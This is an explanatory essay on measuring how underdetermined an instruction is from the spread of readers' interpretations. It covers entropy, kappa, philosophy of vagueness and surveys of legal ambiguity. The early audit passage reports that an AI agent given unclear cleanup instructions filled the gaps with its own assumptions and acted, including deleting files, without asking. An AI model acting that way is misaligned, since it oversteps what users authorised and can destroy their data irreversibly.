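# Measuring How Underdetermined an Instruction Is by Disagreement Among Reasonable Interpreters

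## How disagreement is turned into a measure

A user might tell an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and change files on its own, to "clean up the old reports in this folder". One careful reader would take this to mean moving last year's reports into an archive, another would delete them, and a third would remove only the duplicate copies. All three readings are reasonable. The instruction is underdetermined if what it requires in this case is still open after taking into account everything else that binds the agent, such as earlier requests, company rules and the user's known habits. Researchers cannot observe this property directly, so they measure how much a set of reasonable readers disagree about what an instruction requires and use that as a stand-in.

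Watching one agent act on an instruction is a poor substitute for comparing interpreters, because it shows which reading the agent chose but not how many others were available. In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a personal agent a request similar to the folder request. They asked it to "clean up locally" a directory of exported account data and to delete the large files that were causing lag, although a large file could be either a disposable cache or a critical backup. In every test they ran with an unclear instruction, the agent filled the gaps with its own assumptions and went ahead without asking. The whole audit had only 34 cases, spread over six kinds of risk.

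An instruction can be underdetermined in one case and clear in another. A report dated this morning is not old on any reading, so the instruction settles that it stays. Where an instruction settles nothing, whoever has to act has what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, called strong discretion, meaning that no binding standard directs the decision. Someone who must use judgment to apply a binding standard does not have this discretion, however hard the judgment is. For example, an agent told to keep the latest complete version of each report may struggle to work out which version is complete, but it is not free to choose. Readers can disagree in both situations, so disagreement alone does not prove a gap in the standards.

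### Four sources of unclarity

Philosophers of language use "ambiguous" only for expressions with two or more distinct meanings. "Clean up the old reports and spreadsheets" is ambiguous, since "old" may or may not apply to the spreadsheets.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases. "Old" has one meaning here but no sharp cutoff, so a report from eight months ago is neither clearly old nor clearly not old. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the same word to illustrate how thresholds vary between judges. A 16-year-old and a 50-year-old can reasonably disagree about the age at which a person becomes old.

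An underspecified instruction omits a detail that the reader needs in order to act. If the user says "archive the reports" without naming a destination, every word is clear, but the agent doesn't know where to put the reports. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a man with three sisters announces that he will visit one of them. The phrase has one clear meaning but doesn't specify which sister. Context can supply the missing detail, so a request that is underspecified for one agent may be complete for another. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) includes this dependence on context in its definition.

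Conflict arises when two instructions, each clear enough alone, cannot both be followed. The user wants the old reports gone, but the employer's policy requires keeping all reports for seven years. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in published principles for training AI models, where a requirement to be as helpful to the user as possible often conflicts with safety rules.

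The literature uses "ambiguity" loosely. Vague, underspecified and inconsistent rules all count as "interpretive ambiguity" for He and colleagues, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) applies "ambiguity" to any disagreement about consequences, whatever its source. Benchmarks for agents tend to be stricter. *LHAW* (2026) separates requests with several valid readings from requests that lack critical information, and *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds both defects into the same 48 tasks. In one task, the precise request was to count the lines of a file. The ambiguous version requested a suitable summary, and the version with missing information named the file but did not say what to produce. Over 20,160 runs, missing information lowered the agents' success more than ambiguous information did, in goals, context and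 constraints alike. Some of that gap comes from the design, because agents that asked for clarification got no reply. When Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped, the order reversed for goals.

These benchmarks have an answer key. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary how an instruction names its target, down to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects. The correct object stays fixed, but the agent cannot see which it is. This design suits a study of wrong guesses, but not an instruction that may have no right answer. For such an instruction, a researcher has to rely on how readers interpret it.

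### From an instruction to a number

The researcher first fixes the text of the instruction and everything readers will see with it, since added context can settle what the instruction leaves open. The researcher then chooses the cases, which are the concrete situations to which readers apply the instruction. For the folder, a case might be a listing of forty files with their dates and sizes. The choice of cases strongly affects the result, because readers would nearly all agree about ten-year-old duplicates but not about last quarter's drafts. Dong and colleagues, whose DELTA score follows this procedure, want cases that are realistic but open to debate. They accept that scores can be compared only between texts tested on the same cases with the same readers.

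The interpreters may be people, repeated samples from one model, a panel of models, or one model told to read in several ways. He et al. write an interpreter's verdict as J(s, T(C)), where C is the set of rules, T is a strategy for reading them and s is the scenario to judge. They count a strategy as reasonable if it relies on the text of the rules, has some legal or practical support, and reaches its verdict by coherent reasoning. One of their experiments uses five language models as the reasonable interpreters because the models lean towards different readings by default, which is stronger evidence that the models differ than that each of them reads reasonably.

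Answer options need to be chosen carefully. An open question ("what should the agent do?") lets readers give interpretations that the researcher had not thought of. A verdict question ("the agent deleted the 2021 report; did it comply?") is easier to count, but it forces a yes or a no from people who think the instruction does not address the case. Adding "cannot tell" as an option avoids this, but if every reader chooses it, the spread is zero even though no one could tell whether the agent complied. Dong and colleagues deal with this by asking two questions, whether a policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. Their example is a ban on using AI for homework, applied to a student who has an AI quiz her on course material. A reader who answers no to both questions counts as half a yes, so the policy gets the highest possible score if every reader answers this way.

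Readers answer separately, so that nobody's answer sways anybody else's. The researcher then groups the answers that mean the same, a step that verdict questions make unnecessary, and computes the spread from the share of readers in each group. (When all the answers are samples from one model, the entropy over such groups goes by the name of semantic entropy.)

### Entropy, pairwise disagreement and kappa

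Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the shares of readers behind each reading. Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. It is zero when all the readers agree and reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when they divide evenly among k readings. He and colleagues apply it to verdicts on compliance. The chance that two readers drawn at random differ is

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

which statisticians call the Gini impurity, and on which Dong and colleagues base their score.

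Suppose ten people read the folder instruction, and six would archive, three would delete and one would remove duplicates. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.30 bits. The chance that two random draws from the panel give different readings is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54 if the same person can be drawn twice. It rises to 0.60, or 27 of the 45 possible pairs, if the draws must be two different people. This gap grows as panels shrink, so anyone comparing panels of different sizes has to know which version each study used.

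Entropy and pairwise disagreement usually move together. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a reanalysis of crowd workers' codings of texts with normalized entropy (entropy divided by its maximum) in place of Gini impurity. Average entropy was still higher on texts where the human coders disagreed (0.789) than on texts where they agreed (0.593). The two measures can still rank a pair of instructions differently, because entropy gives more weight to rare readings. A split of five to five has an entropy of 1 bit and pairwise disagreement of 0.50. A split of seven, one, one and one has higher entropy (1.36 bits) but slightly lower pairwise disagreement (0.48).

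Kappa, the usual statistic in annotation research, corrects for the agreement that readers would reach by luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of agreeing pairs, averaged over all cases. Pₑ is the share expected if readers answered at random but kept the overall proportions of each answer. In Fleiss's version, for panels of more than two readers, Pₑ is the sum of the squared proportions. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

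Kappa describes a set of cases and is no use for a single one. With ten readers and only the folder question, Fleiss's formula gives −0.11 for every split short of unanimity. With many cases, kappa measures how well the answers distinguish one case from another, rather than openness. If the ten readers judge whether the agent may delete each of twenty files, and nine say no and one says yes every time, pairs agree 80 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, so kappa is again −0.11. If the nine-to-one majority instead favours deletion for half of the files, pairs still agree 80 per cent of the time and the entropy on each file is still 0.47 bits, but chance agreement drops to 50 per cent and kappa rises to 0.60.

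The same caution applies to published figures. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports Fleiss's kappa for four people who judged how pairs of sentences relate. Kappa was 0.65 on whether one sentence follows from the other, 0.62 on whether they contradict, and 0.44 on whether neither holds. The lowest figure may mean that "neither" is the hardest label to apply, but kappa also depends on the proportions of each answer, so it isn't enough on its own to show this.

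### What counts as the same answer

All of these figures depend on how the researcher first groups the answers. Archiving and removing duplicates both preserve all the information. If they count as one reading, the folder's entropy falls from 1.30 to about 0.88 bits, and the chance of differing falls from 0.54 to 0.42. But removing duplicates could instead be grouped with deleting, since both erase files. A researcher could equally well split the archivers into those who would compress the reports and those who would only move them.

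| Grouping of the ten answers | Split | Entropy (bits) | Chance of differing | Entropy ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action separate | 6–3–1 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Archive with remove duplicates | 7–3 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Delete with remove duplicates | 6–4 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Archivers split three and three | 3–3–3–1 | 1.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Merging groups never raises the raw entropy, but in the last column it raises the normalized entropy, because the maximum possible entropy falls by a larger proportion than the raw entropy does. Two studies of the same answers could therefore correctly report opposite effects of a coarser grouping, if one used raw entropy and the other used normalized entropy.

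No grouping is right for every purpose. Someone worried about lost data has reason to group archiving with removing duplicates, while someone studying how people understood the words may prefer to group by interpretation. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) distinguishes spread over answers from spread over interpretations, and the folder example shows why. Suppose the six archivers took "clean up" to mean tidying, and the other four took it to mean freeing space and differed only about how. Then 0.97 of the 1.30 bits, about three quarters, comes from disagreement about what the instruction meant, and the rest comes from differences in how the four would carry out a goal they agree on.

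Entropy also depends only on the share of readers who choose each answer, not on what the answers are, as the proofs in *From Answers to Interpretations* make explicit. If six readers chose deleting and three chose archiving, the entropy would again be 1.30 bits, though the user whose reports are at stake would probably not consider it the same result.

### How many readers

A small panel gives a coarse scale. Five judges who answer yes or no can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the entropy on any one case is 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. A single dissenter, who may have made a mistake, raises the score most of the way to its maximum, and a second adds only 0.25. He et al. average the scores of a five-model panel over thousands of scenarios, which gives values in between, but these averages are hard to interpret. An average of 0.36 could mean that half of the scenarios split 4–1 and the rest were unanimous,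 or that 37 per cent split 3–2 and the rest were unanimous.

Small panels also miss minority readings. If one reader in five in the population would dissent, a random panel of five will be unanimous about 33 per cent of the time, a panel of ten about 11 per cent, and a panel of thirty about 0.12 per cent. These figures assume that readers are independent, and five models trained on much the same text may provide fewer than five independent readings.

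Dong and colleagues tested how many generated cases and simulated readers they needed for stable scores. They scored a set of policies with 60 cases and 30 readers, then recomputed the scores from random subsets, a hundred times for each subset size. The ranking of the policies came close to the full ranking well before the subsets included all the cases and readers. They point out that every subset came from the same pool, so the test does not show that a new set of cases and readers would produce the same ranking.

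## What disagreement can and cannot show about missing standards

A stable score from a large panel establishes how much readers disagree about an instruction. Whether the instruction leaves anything open depends on how disagreement relates to openness. The constitutive claim is that they are the same thing. On this view, what an instruction requires is determined by how competent people take it, so if they split over whether the agent may delete last quarter's drafts, the instruction leaves that open. The weaker evidential claim treats disagreement as a sign of a gap in the standards, one that usually accompanies a gap but can also occur without one.

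Surveying the right people well is enough for a researcher who accepts the constitutive claim, but under the evidential claim the researcher also has to find out how often disagreement is a misleading sign of missing standards.

### Defining vagueness by usage

For single words, the constitutive claim has an exact version. The philosopher Max Black (1937), in *Vagueness*, defined a word's vagueness by how consistently its users apply it. Suppose that many observers judge, over and over, whether a word L applies to an object x, and that M of the judgments are yes and N are no. The consistency of application is the value that the ratio approaches as the observers and judgments multiply:

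C(L, x) = lim M/N

Black's ratio C is very large where nearly everybody applies the word, close to zero where nearly everybody withholds it, and close to 1 in the doubtful region between. Over a series of objects that change by small steps, C falls steeply for a precise word and gradually for a vague one. If a share p of the judgments are yes, C equals p/(1 − p), and the chance that two randomly drawn judgments differ is 2C/(1 + C)². That chance is 0.50 when C is 1, and 0.32 when C is 4 or ¼. C therefore determines the rate of pairwise disagreement and also shows which answer is more common.

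The mathematician Émile Borel had described vague words similarly thirty years earlier. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought that such words leave room for speakers to differ, and that questions about what counts as a heap are badly posed if they require a yes-or-no answer.

Black's definition is too narrow for the constitutive claim. He distinguished vagueness from ambiguity, and his ratio does not obviously apply to an instruction that omits the destination folder or conflicts with company policy. The ratio also depends on how the researcher collects the judgments. In one experiment Black had people divide a graded series at a single point, and he acknowledged that they might tend to cut it in the middle. His remedies were to lengthen the series at both ends or to paste it round a cylinder. People who cut in the middle because it is the middle agree for a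 reason unrelated to the word. A defender of the constitutive claim therefore has to say which testing conditions count.

Two years later, in *Vagueness and Logic*, Hempel treated it as agreed that scientific and everyday terms are vague, and asked first what the concept of vagueness means and what its logical status is. That question separates claims about how people apply a word from claims about what the word determines. A record of people's usage directly supports only the first kind of claim, and it takes a further argument to show what the word, or an instruction containing it, determines.

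Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, proposes a weaker condition related to Black's definition. Roughly, a word is vague only if competent speakers need not all agree on where to apply it, where to deny it and where to respond in some other way, as an object changes by small steps. Bolton offers this only as a necessary condition, so speakers may also disagree about a word for reasons other than its vagueness, which is all the evidential claim requires.

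### Right answers that competent people dispute

The constitutive claim fails if a question can have a right answer that competent people dispute. In legal philosophy, H.L.A. Hart held that where it is unclear whether a law applies, the judge has discretion and there is no uniquely correct answer, as a post on the Oxford Law Blogs explains. Dworkin's *No Right Answer?* (1978) argues instead that even hard cases almost always have a right answer. He pointed out that lawyers and judges argue as though one side were right, even when the profession is deeply divided. Inferring from this division that there is no right answer requires a further premise, roughly that a legal claim is true only if someone could demonstrate it. Dworkin rejected that premise.

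He also denied that vague words leave gaps in the law. Suppose a statute makes sacrilegious contracts invalid. "Sacrilegious" has borderline cases, but the legal system may have a rule of construction that tells judges to treat a contract as sacrilegious only if it indisputably is. Under that rule, every borderline contract is valid.

The best response to a rule for doubtful cases is that people can still disagree about which cases are doubtful. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott 1997) develops this objection, which the legal philosophers Joseph Raz and Brian Bix had raised earlier. Clear cases shade into doubtful ones with no sharp line between them, so judges who disagree about whether a contract is sacrilegious can also disagree about whether it is indisputably sacrilegious. Similarly, the standing order "when in doubt, do not delete" settles many cases for an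 agent, but two careful agents can still differ over what counts as doubt.

Dworkin had another defence, which depends on how his opponents word their claim. They tend to say that in a borderline case it is neither true nor false that the contract is sacrilegious. But if it is not true, the rule of construction applies and the contract stands. The philosopher Timothy Williamson found a worse problem with this wording. Let p be the claim that the contract is sacrilegious. Calling p true is the same as asserting p, so anyone who denies both that p is true and that not-p is true has asserted both not-p and not-not-p, which is a contradiction. Endicott's solution is that Dworkin's opponent can decline to assert either p or not-p, instead of asserting that neither is true.

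A survey reader who ticks "the instruction does not settle this" is claiming that the standards have a gap. Ticking "cannot tell" does not make that claim, because someone who believes there is a right answer but has failed to find it would also tick it.

Williamson's own theory is that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On this view, a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so a report becomes old at an exact moment that nobody can discover. As Endicott presents the theory, statistics of assent and dissent do not fix what is true, because speakers can be systematically mistaken. Usage still determines meaning in the limited sense that meaning cannot change unless usage changes, but there is no formula for working out a word's meaning from its usage. If Williamson is right, Black's ratio measures how people respond near a boundary, and a split panel shows only that its members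 cannot tell where the boundary lies.

Critics reply that the theory needs to explain the ignorance. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, asks why we cannot locate these cut-offs, and why we do not even have a clear idea of what locating one would involve. Someone who has measured the water in a glass that is two-thirds full may still be unwilling to say whether it is "pretty full", and it is hard to name a fact they are missing.

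Endicott imagines a community of two speakers. One is disposed to call it dark from 8:30 in the evening and the other only from 8:50, so at 8:40 they disagree. On Williamson's account, their usage makes one of them right and even fixes a first nanosecond of darkness, but nothing further about how they speak seems to give a reason to side with either. Williamson can answer that this only repeats the intuition he rejects. Endicott's more damaging objection is that the account needs an exact list of the people whose usage counts. "English speaker" is itself vague, so if the usage of English speakers fixes the boundaries of vague words, it must also fix who the English speakers are. Black faces a version of this problem, because his ratio has no value until someone chooses the observers.

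Dworkin and Williamson can both accept that spread among interpretations is evidence of difficulty. Their arguments count against treating spread as all there is to underdetermination, and the replies to them show at most that some questions have no answer, not which ones. Someone who has to act on an instruction gets no more guidance from an answer nobody can discover than from a missing one. The difference matters more to someone who later wants to blame the agent for getting it wrong.

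### How the inference fails in each direction

Readers can disagree about a case that the instruction settles, because some of them make mistakes. A person who is still learning English may not know whether to call a man with no hair bald. Endicott does not count this hesitation as vagueness, since it comes from not knowing the language well. Fluent readers also make mistakes, such as skipping a line or misreading a date.

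Unequal information can also make readers disagree about a case that a standard settles. Suppose four of ten readers know that company policy forbids deleting reports less than seven years old, and six do not. The four say that the agent may not delete a report from 2023, and the six say that it may. The entropy of their answers is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum for two answers, even though the policy settles the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes borderline cases that are unanswerable only by a given means from absolute ones, which no inquiry can settle because the question is incomplete. Its example of an absolute case is whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, which facts about his anatomy would not settle. The disagreement about the report is of the first kind and should disappear once all ten readers have the policy.

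Motive is a third source of disagreement. A manager who needs disk space and a compliance officer who is responsible for lost records may read "clean up" differently because of what each stands to lose, and both may be sincere.

Interpreters can also agree on an instruction that has a gap. Ten professional archivists might all take "clean up the old reports" to mean archiving them, because archiving is their job, although nothing in the instruction or its context rules out deletion. Similarly, repeated samples from one model can all give the same reading of an instruction that allows several, which researchers call semantic collapse. Such agreement reflects a habit the interpreters share, which the user who gave the instruction may not have.

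Readers may also agree because they all see that the text does not settle the question. Endicott discusses an invented definition of "minor" that includes people under seventeen and excludes people over eighteen. It does not specify whether seventeen-year-olds are minors, and any careful reader will notice this. A real regulation in Ontario forbids people to catch a bullfrog in certain areas unless its tibia, the shinbone, is at least five centimetres long. The measurement is precise, but the rule does not settle whether people may catch a frog with one tibia above the limit and one below. A whole panel might recognise this and answer "not settled", in which case there would be a clear gap in the rule but no disagreement among the readers.

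When an instruction leaves a choice to the interpreter, the amount of disagreement depends on the question asked. Suppose a person going to the shop asks how many bananas to buy, and the answer is "enough". Endicott points out that the shopper must then choose an amount, based on whatever makes an amount suitable. If ten people are asked how many bananas they would buy, their numbers will probably differ, but if they are asked whether the request specifies a number, they should all say that it does not. The first question measures how people use their freedom and the second measures whether they think they have any, so researchers who ask only one can easily mistake the result for an answer to the other.

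### Three courts and three plain meanings

These failures matter to lawyers in practice because whether a court finds a text ambiguous can greatly affect a case. In *Ambiguity in Law*, an *ABA Journal* column, Garner accepts that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity, since judges and lawyers can be mistaken. But he holds that persistent disagreement among careful readers is evidence that a text supports more than one serious reading.

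Garner gives the example of a familiar sequence of appeals. The trial court declares that a provision unambiguously means X. The intermediate court reverses, saying that it unambiguously means Y. The highest court then decides that both were wrong and that the provision unambiguously means Z. Garner allows that the highest court may well have found the best interpretation, but he counts the disagreement among three serious courts as at least some evidence against their claims that the provision was unambiguous.

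The example also shows why asking readers directly whether a text is clear can mislead. If a researcher recorded what each court took the provision to mean, the answers would divide evenly among three readings, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. If the researcher instead asked whether the provision was ambiguous, all three courts would say no, and the entropy would be zero. The courts also have a motive for saying no. A court that finds ambiguity may have to favour the defendant in a criminal case or admit outside evidence in a contract dispute, and the judges' own choice becomes more visible. Garner observes that courts often call the losing argument plausible or substantial but stop short of calling it reasonable.

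Three courts are weaker evidence than three independent readers in one respect, because the higher courts know what the lower ones decided. Appeals also tend to concern points that both sides think they might win, so they are a poor sample of legal texts in general. But each court has heard full argument, which few survey participants have.

Another case from the same column shows how agreement could mislead. A contract requires shipment on the vessel *Peerless*, and there are two ships of that name. The words have one meaning but do not pick out one ship. Ten readers who had all heard of the same *Peerless* would agree about what the contract requires, but only because none of them knew about the other ship.

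### How far spread should move an estimate

Bayes's rule gives the evidential claim a numerical form. All the numbers here are assumed for illustration. Suppose that 30 per cent of the instructions in some collection have a gap in the case under test. Suppose also that readers show marked spread on 80 per cent of the instructions with a gap and on 30 per cent of those without one. Then

P(gap | spread) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

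P(gap | agreement) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.55 ≈ 0.11

In a hundred instructions, 45 would show spread, and 21 of those would have no gap. Spread raises the probability from 0.30 to only a little better than even, while agreement lowers it to about one in nine. The results are sensitive to the assumed rates:

| Spread where there is a gap | Spread where there is none | Probability of a gap after spread | Probability of a gap after agreement |
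|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Giving readers careful instructions and equal information should move a study from the third row towards the second, by removing spread that has other causes. The last row represents readers with strong shared habits, who often agree even where there is a gap. If such a panel agrees, the probability of a gap falls only from 0.30 to 0.23. Under the constitutive claim, the two rates are 100 per cent and zero, so spread occurs if and only if there is a gap.

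If a second panel also splits and its errors are independent of the first panel's, the probability in the first row rises from 0.53 to 0.75. The increase is not justified if both panels lacked the same company policy, because that omission would explain both splits.

### Who counts as reasonable

These rates depend on who is on the panel, and "reasonable" is a poor criterion for choosing its members. The word is vague, as Garner notes, and legal doctrine almost never specifies how much support a competing reading needs to count as reasonable.

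If the test for a reasonable interpreter requires only fluency in the language, the panel includes people who misunderstood the instruction, and their errors add to the spread. A stricter test excludes anyone whose reading lacks adequate support, but to apply it the researcher needs a view about which readings the instruction supports, which is what the panel was meant to find out. Suppose seven of ten readers say that the agent may not delete a certain file and three say that it may. The entropy of their answers is 0.88 bits. If the researcher excludes the three because no reasonable person could have given their answer, the entropy falls to zero even though the instruction has not changed.

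In an early case of this, Black proposed rejecting the testimony of any observer who claimed to have found the point where a graded series divides, and he made this rule part of his definition of a "normal" observer. If Williamson is right that such a point exists, Black's test would exclude even an observer who happened to name it correctly.

The choice of community raises the same difficulty. Endicott imagines two towns, Towcester and Bicester, whose inhabitants differ slightly in when they call someone thin. Even if everyone within each town agreed, a panel drawn from both would disagree. Similarly, a company's staff might all know that "clean up" means "archive" there, while outsiders split three ways. Which panel to rely on depends on whether the company's custom binds the agent, and we can't determine that by counting readers.

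A partial remedy is to choose readers by how they reach a verdict, regardless of what the verdict is. The three criteria that He and colleagues set for a reasonable reading strategy mostly work this way. Researchers can also screen readers with cases that nobody disputes, such as whether a report dated this morning is old. But as Endicott explains it, Dworkin thought that legal disputes over contested concepts typically concern pivotal cases, which each side regards as clear. If the screening questions include a pivotal case, each side will judge the other incompetent. Using only questions that both sides answer alike is safer, as is reporting the spread of verdicts under both a looser and a stricter test. If the spread nearly disappears under the stricter test, the excluded readers' reasons deserve a closer look before anyone calls them errors.

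### Five checks on observed spread

Five checks can help to separate spread that comes from a gap from spread that has other causes.

The first check is whether the spread persists with more readers. A lone dissenter in a panel of five may have made a careless mistake. If two readers in a hundred make such a mistake on a question with an obvious answer, the entropy in a large panel will be about 0.14 bits. If a fifth of the population reads the instruction differently, the entropy will stay as high as in the panel of five. A spread that persists shows that the minority reading is not an accident of who was asked, but that reading may still be wrong, since a common misconception also persists in a large sample.

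The second check is to ask the same readers the same question some weeks later. Readers who repeat their answer probably hold a view, whereas slips should vary from one time to the next. Changed answers are harder to interpret. The philosopher Charles Peirce, whom Black discusses, attributed a statement's indeterminacy partly to the speaker's own habits, so the same person might take the statement to exclude a state of affairs one day and allow it the next. A reader who wavers may therefore be responding correctly to an unsettled case. Including undisputed cases helps identify careless readers, who will waver on those too. Consistent answers on the retest show that the spread is stable, but a stable bias would also produce them.

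Next, each reader must explain their verdict, and a reviewer must check the explanation for misread words, missing facts and personal stakes. Textualist judges similarly recognise ambiguity only if several interpretations remain viable after they have applied all the accepted interpretive tools, a requirement Garner considers sound. Disagreement that remains after the reviewer's check shows that competent people can defend more than one reading. It is better evidence of a gap than the first two checks can provide, but on Dworkin's view one of the defensible readings may still be the best.

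The fourth check is whether readers disagree less after clarification, and how to interpret a drop depends on what the clarification adds. If the researcher shows everyone a retention policy that already bound the agent, and the readers then agree, the standards were complete and the readers lacked information. If the user decides for the first time that old reports belong in the archive, and the readers then agree, their agreement points to a gap in the part of the instruction that the user changed.

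Clarifying a vague word can also replace the original question with a different one. Black compares "The hall was half full" with a statement that the number of people was exactly half the number of seats. One extra person makes the second statement false but not the first. Readers will agree more about the exact version, but it is a different claim. Similarly, "delete reports more than 180 days old" would end most arguments about "old" without showing that "old" had meant 180 days.

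The last check is whether spread predicts later disputes. A researcher scores a set of instructions, then counts the complaints, reversals or lawsuits that each one later produces. If instructions with high spread lead to more disputes, drafters can use the score to decide which sentences to rewrite first. Disputes depend on money and motive as well as wording, so the researcher should compare instructions with similar stakes. Even a strong correlation would not settle the philosophical disagreement, since Dworkin and Williamson can both expect people to quarrel most over the questions whose answers are hardest to find.

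## Surveys of people reading legal texts

Surveys of people reading legal texts let researchers directly examine two of these problems, the effect of readers' motives and the effect of the question's wording. Courts have practical reasons to care about the results. *How Clear is "Clear"?* quotes Chief Justice John Marshall's 1805 view that a judge has nothing to interpret when a statute's words are plain, but looks for help from any source when they are ambiguous.

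### One reader's doubt and disagreement among readers

A person who calls a statute ambiguous may mean that they are unsure what it requires, or that readers would disagree about it even if each is sure of their own reading. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) separated these two claims in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* and surveyed nearly 1,000 law students to see whether the difference matters in practice.

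Entropy can separate them too. Suppose each reader i gives a probability pᵢ that the agent may delete a certain file. Write h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no question when "yes" has probability p, and p̄ for the average of the readers' probabilities. Then

h(p̄) = average of h(pᵢ) + disagreement

The average on the right measures how unsure individual readers are. Disagreement is the remainder, which is zero only if all the readers give the same probability.

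| How likely ten readers think it is that the agent may delete the file | Total (bits) | Individual doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five are certain it may, five are certain it may not | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All ten say 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five say 90%, five say 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All ten say 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first row, every reader finds the instruction clear, but they understand it differently. The legal scholar Lawrence Solan called this "pernicious ambiguity" in *Pernicious Ambiguity in Contracts and Statutes* (2004). These readers have no reason to ask for clarification. Two companies can sign a contract, each confident of what it means, and learn of their disagreement only when one accuses the other of breaking it. A researcher finds the split only by comparing readings, as with Garner's three courts, which each called the same provision unambiguous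 but gave it a different meaning.

Comparing verdicts has its own weakness, because it may not distinguish the two rows. If the ten readers in the second row have to answer yes or no, they will probably split too, since each of them is guessing. Asking readers how sure they are would distinguish the rows, but only if nothing besides the text affects their confidence.

### Asking whether a text is ambiguous

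*Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), a post on the law blog Litigation and Trial, reproduces one of the survey's items, which came from a real drug case. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of five years for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant was selling 50 milligrams of LSD on blotter paper, and the drug and paper together weighed five grams. He argued that the paper did not count towards the weight, and the government argued that it did.

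Farnsworth and colleagues asked students whether a statute was ambiguous, whether two different readings of it were plausible, and whether ordinary readers of English would agree about the best reading. Answers to the first two questions depended heavily on which policy outcome the students wanted, but answers to the third did not show this bias. A follow-up paper, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2011), adds that students with strong policy preferences had been much less likely to call a statute ambiguous when asked for their own opinion.

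The proposed explanation is that people who are asked whether a text is ambiguous check how sure they feel about the best reading, and wanting a particular outcome makes them feel surer. Asking them about other readers makes them consider what someone else would say. If this is right, strong feelings on both sides of an issue can produce pernicious ambiguity, where each side thinks the statute clearly supports the outcome it prefers. A survey that only asked people whether the text was ambiguous would then find the least ambiguity on the issues people care about most.

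According to Litigation and Trial, the legal scholar William Eskridge objected that repeatedly asking the students which reading was "better" invited them to say how the law ought to be. This wording could explain some of the bias, but the same researchers' 2011 survey used narrower wording and still found a strong effect of preference.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, objected instead that the students had only an isolated clause, while the judges in the LSD case had the whole statute. The statute set separate punishment levels for pure and diluted PCP, but for all other drugs it counted the entire mixture. Easterbrook thought this implied that the weight of the paper carrying the LSD counted. If so, disagreement among the students is evidence about the excerpt they read, but much weaker evidence about the statute.

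Easterbrook was also surprised that so many first-year students found the statute clear. By his account, every judge on his court and every Supreme Court justice who heard the case considered it ambiguous, and they disagreed only about how to respond. Some used the surrounding text to estimate the most likely meaning. Others considered practical effects and the rule of lenity, which favours the defendant when a criminal statute is in doubt, and voted for the defendant. Garner's three courts, by contrast, all found their text unambiguous. In both examples the judges agreed about whether the text was ambiguous but disagreed about the result, so their views on ambiguity do not indicate how much they will disagree about the result.

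### Asking what a text means

The 2011 paper extends the work from ambiguity to meaning. Farnsworth and colleagues surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester, and report four Supreme Court cases in detail:

- A statute lengthens the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offence. Does offering to trade a gun for cocaine count as using it?
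- A statute punishes anyone who "knowingly" ships sexually explicit recordings of minors. Must the seller have known that the performer was a minor?
- A statute punishes false statements on matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Must the speaker have known that an agency was involved?
- A statute lets the winner of certain civil lawsuits recover "a reasonable attorney's fee". Does this include fees paid to experts who advised the attorney?

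Each student said who should win as a matter of policy, ignoring the text, and how strongly they felt about it. Each also chose between the two sides' readings, ignoring policy. Some said which reading better fit the text's ordinary meaning, some which better fit what its drafters intended, and some which ordinary readers of English would choose. The four answers ranged from "the defendant's reading" to "the government's reading", with two "probably" answers in between. The researchers varied the order of the questions between cases and found that the order made no difference.

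Their regressions estimate how far a student's answer moves on this four-point scale for each one-point move in policy preference. A value of 0 would mean that preference had no effect on average, and 1 would mean that the answer moved a full point.

| Case | Ordinary meaning | Drafters' intent | Ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun trade | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Explicit recordings | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
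| False statements | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Expert fees | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

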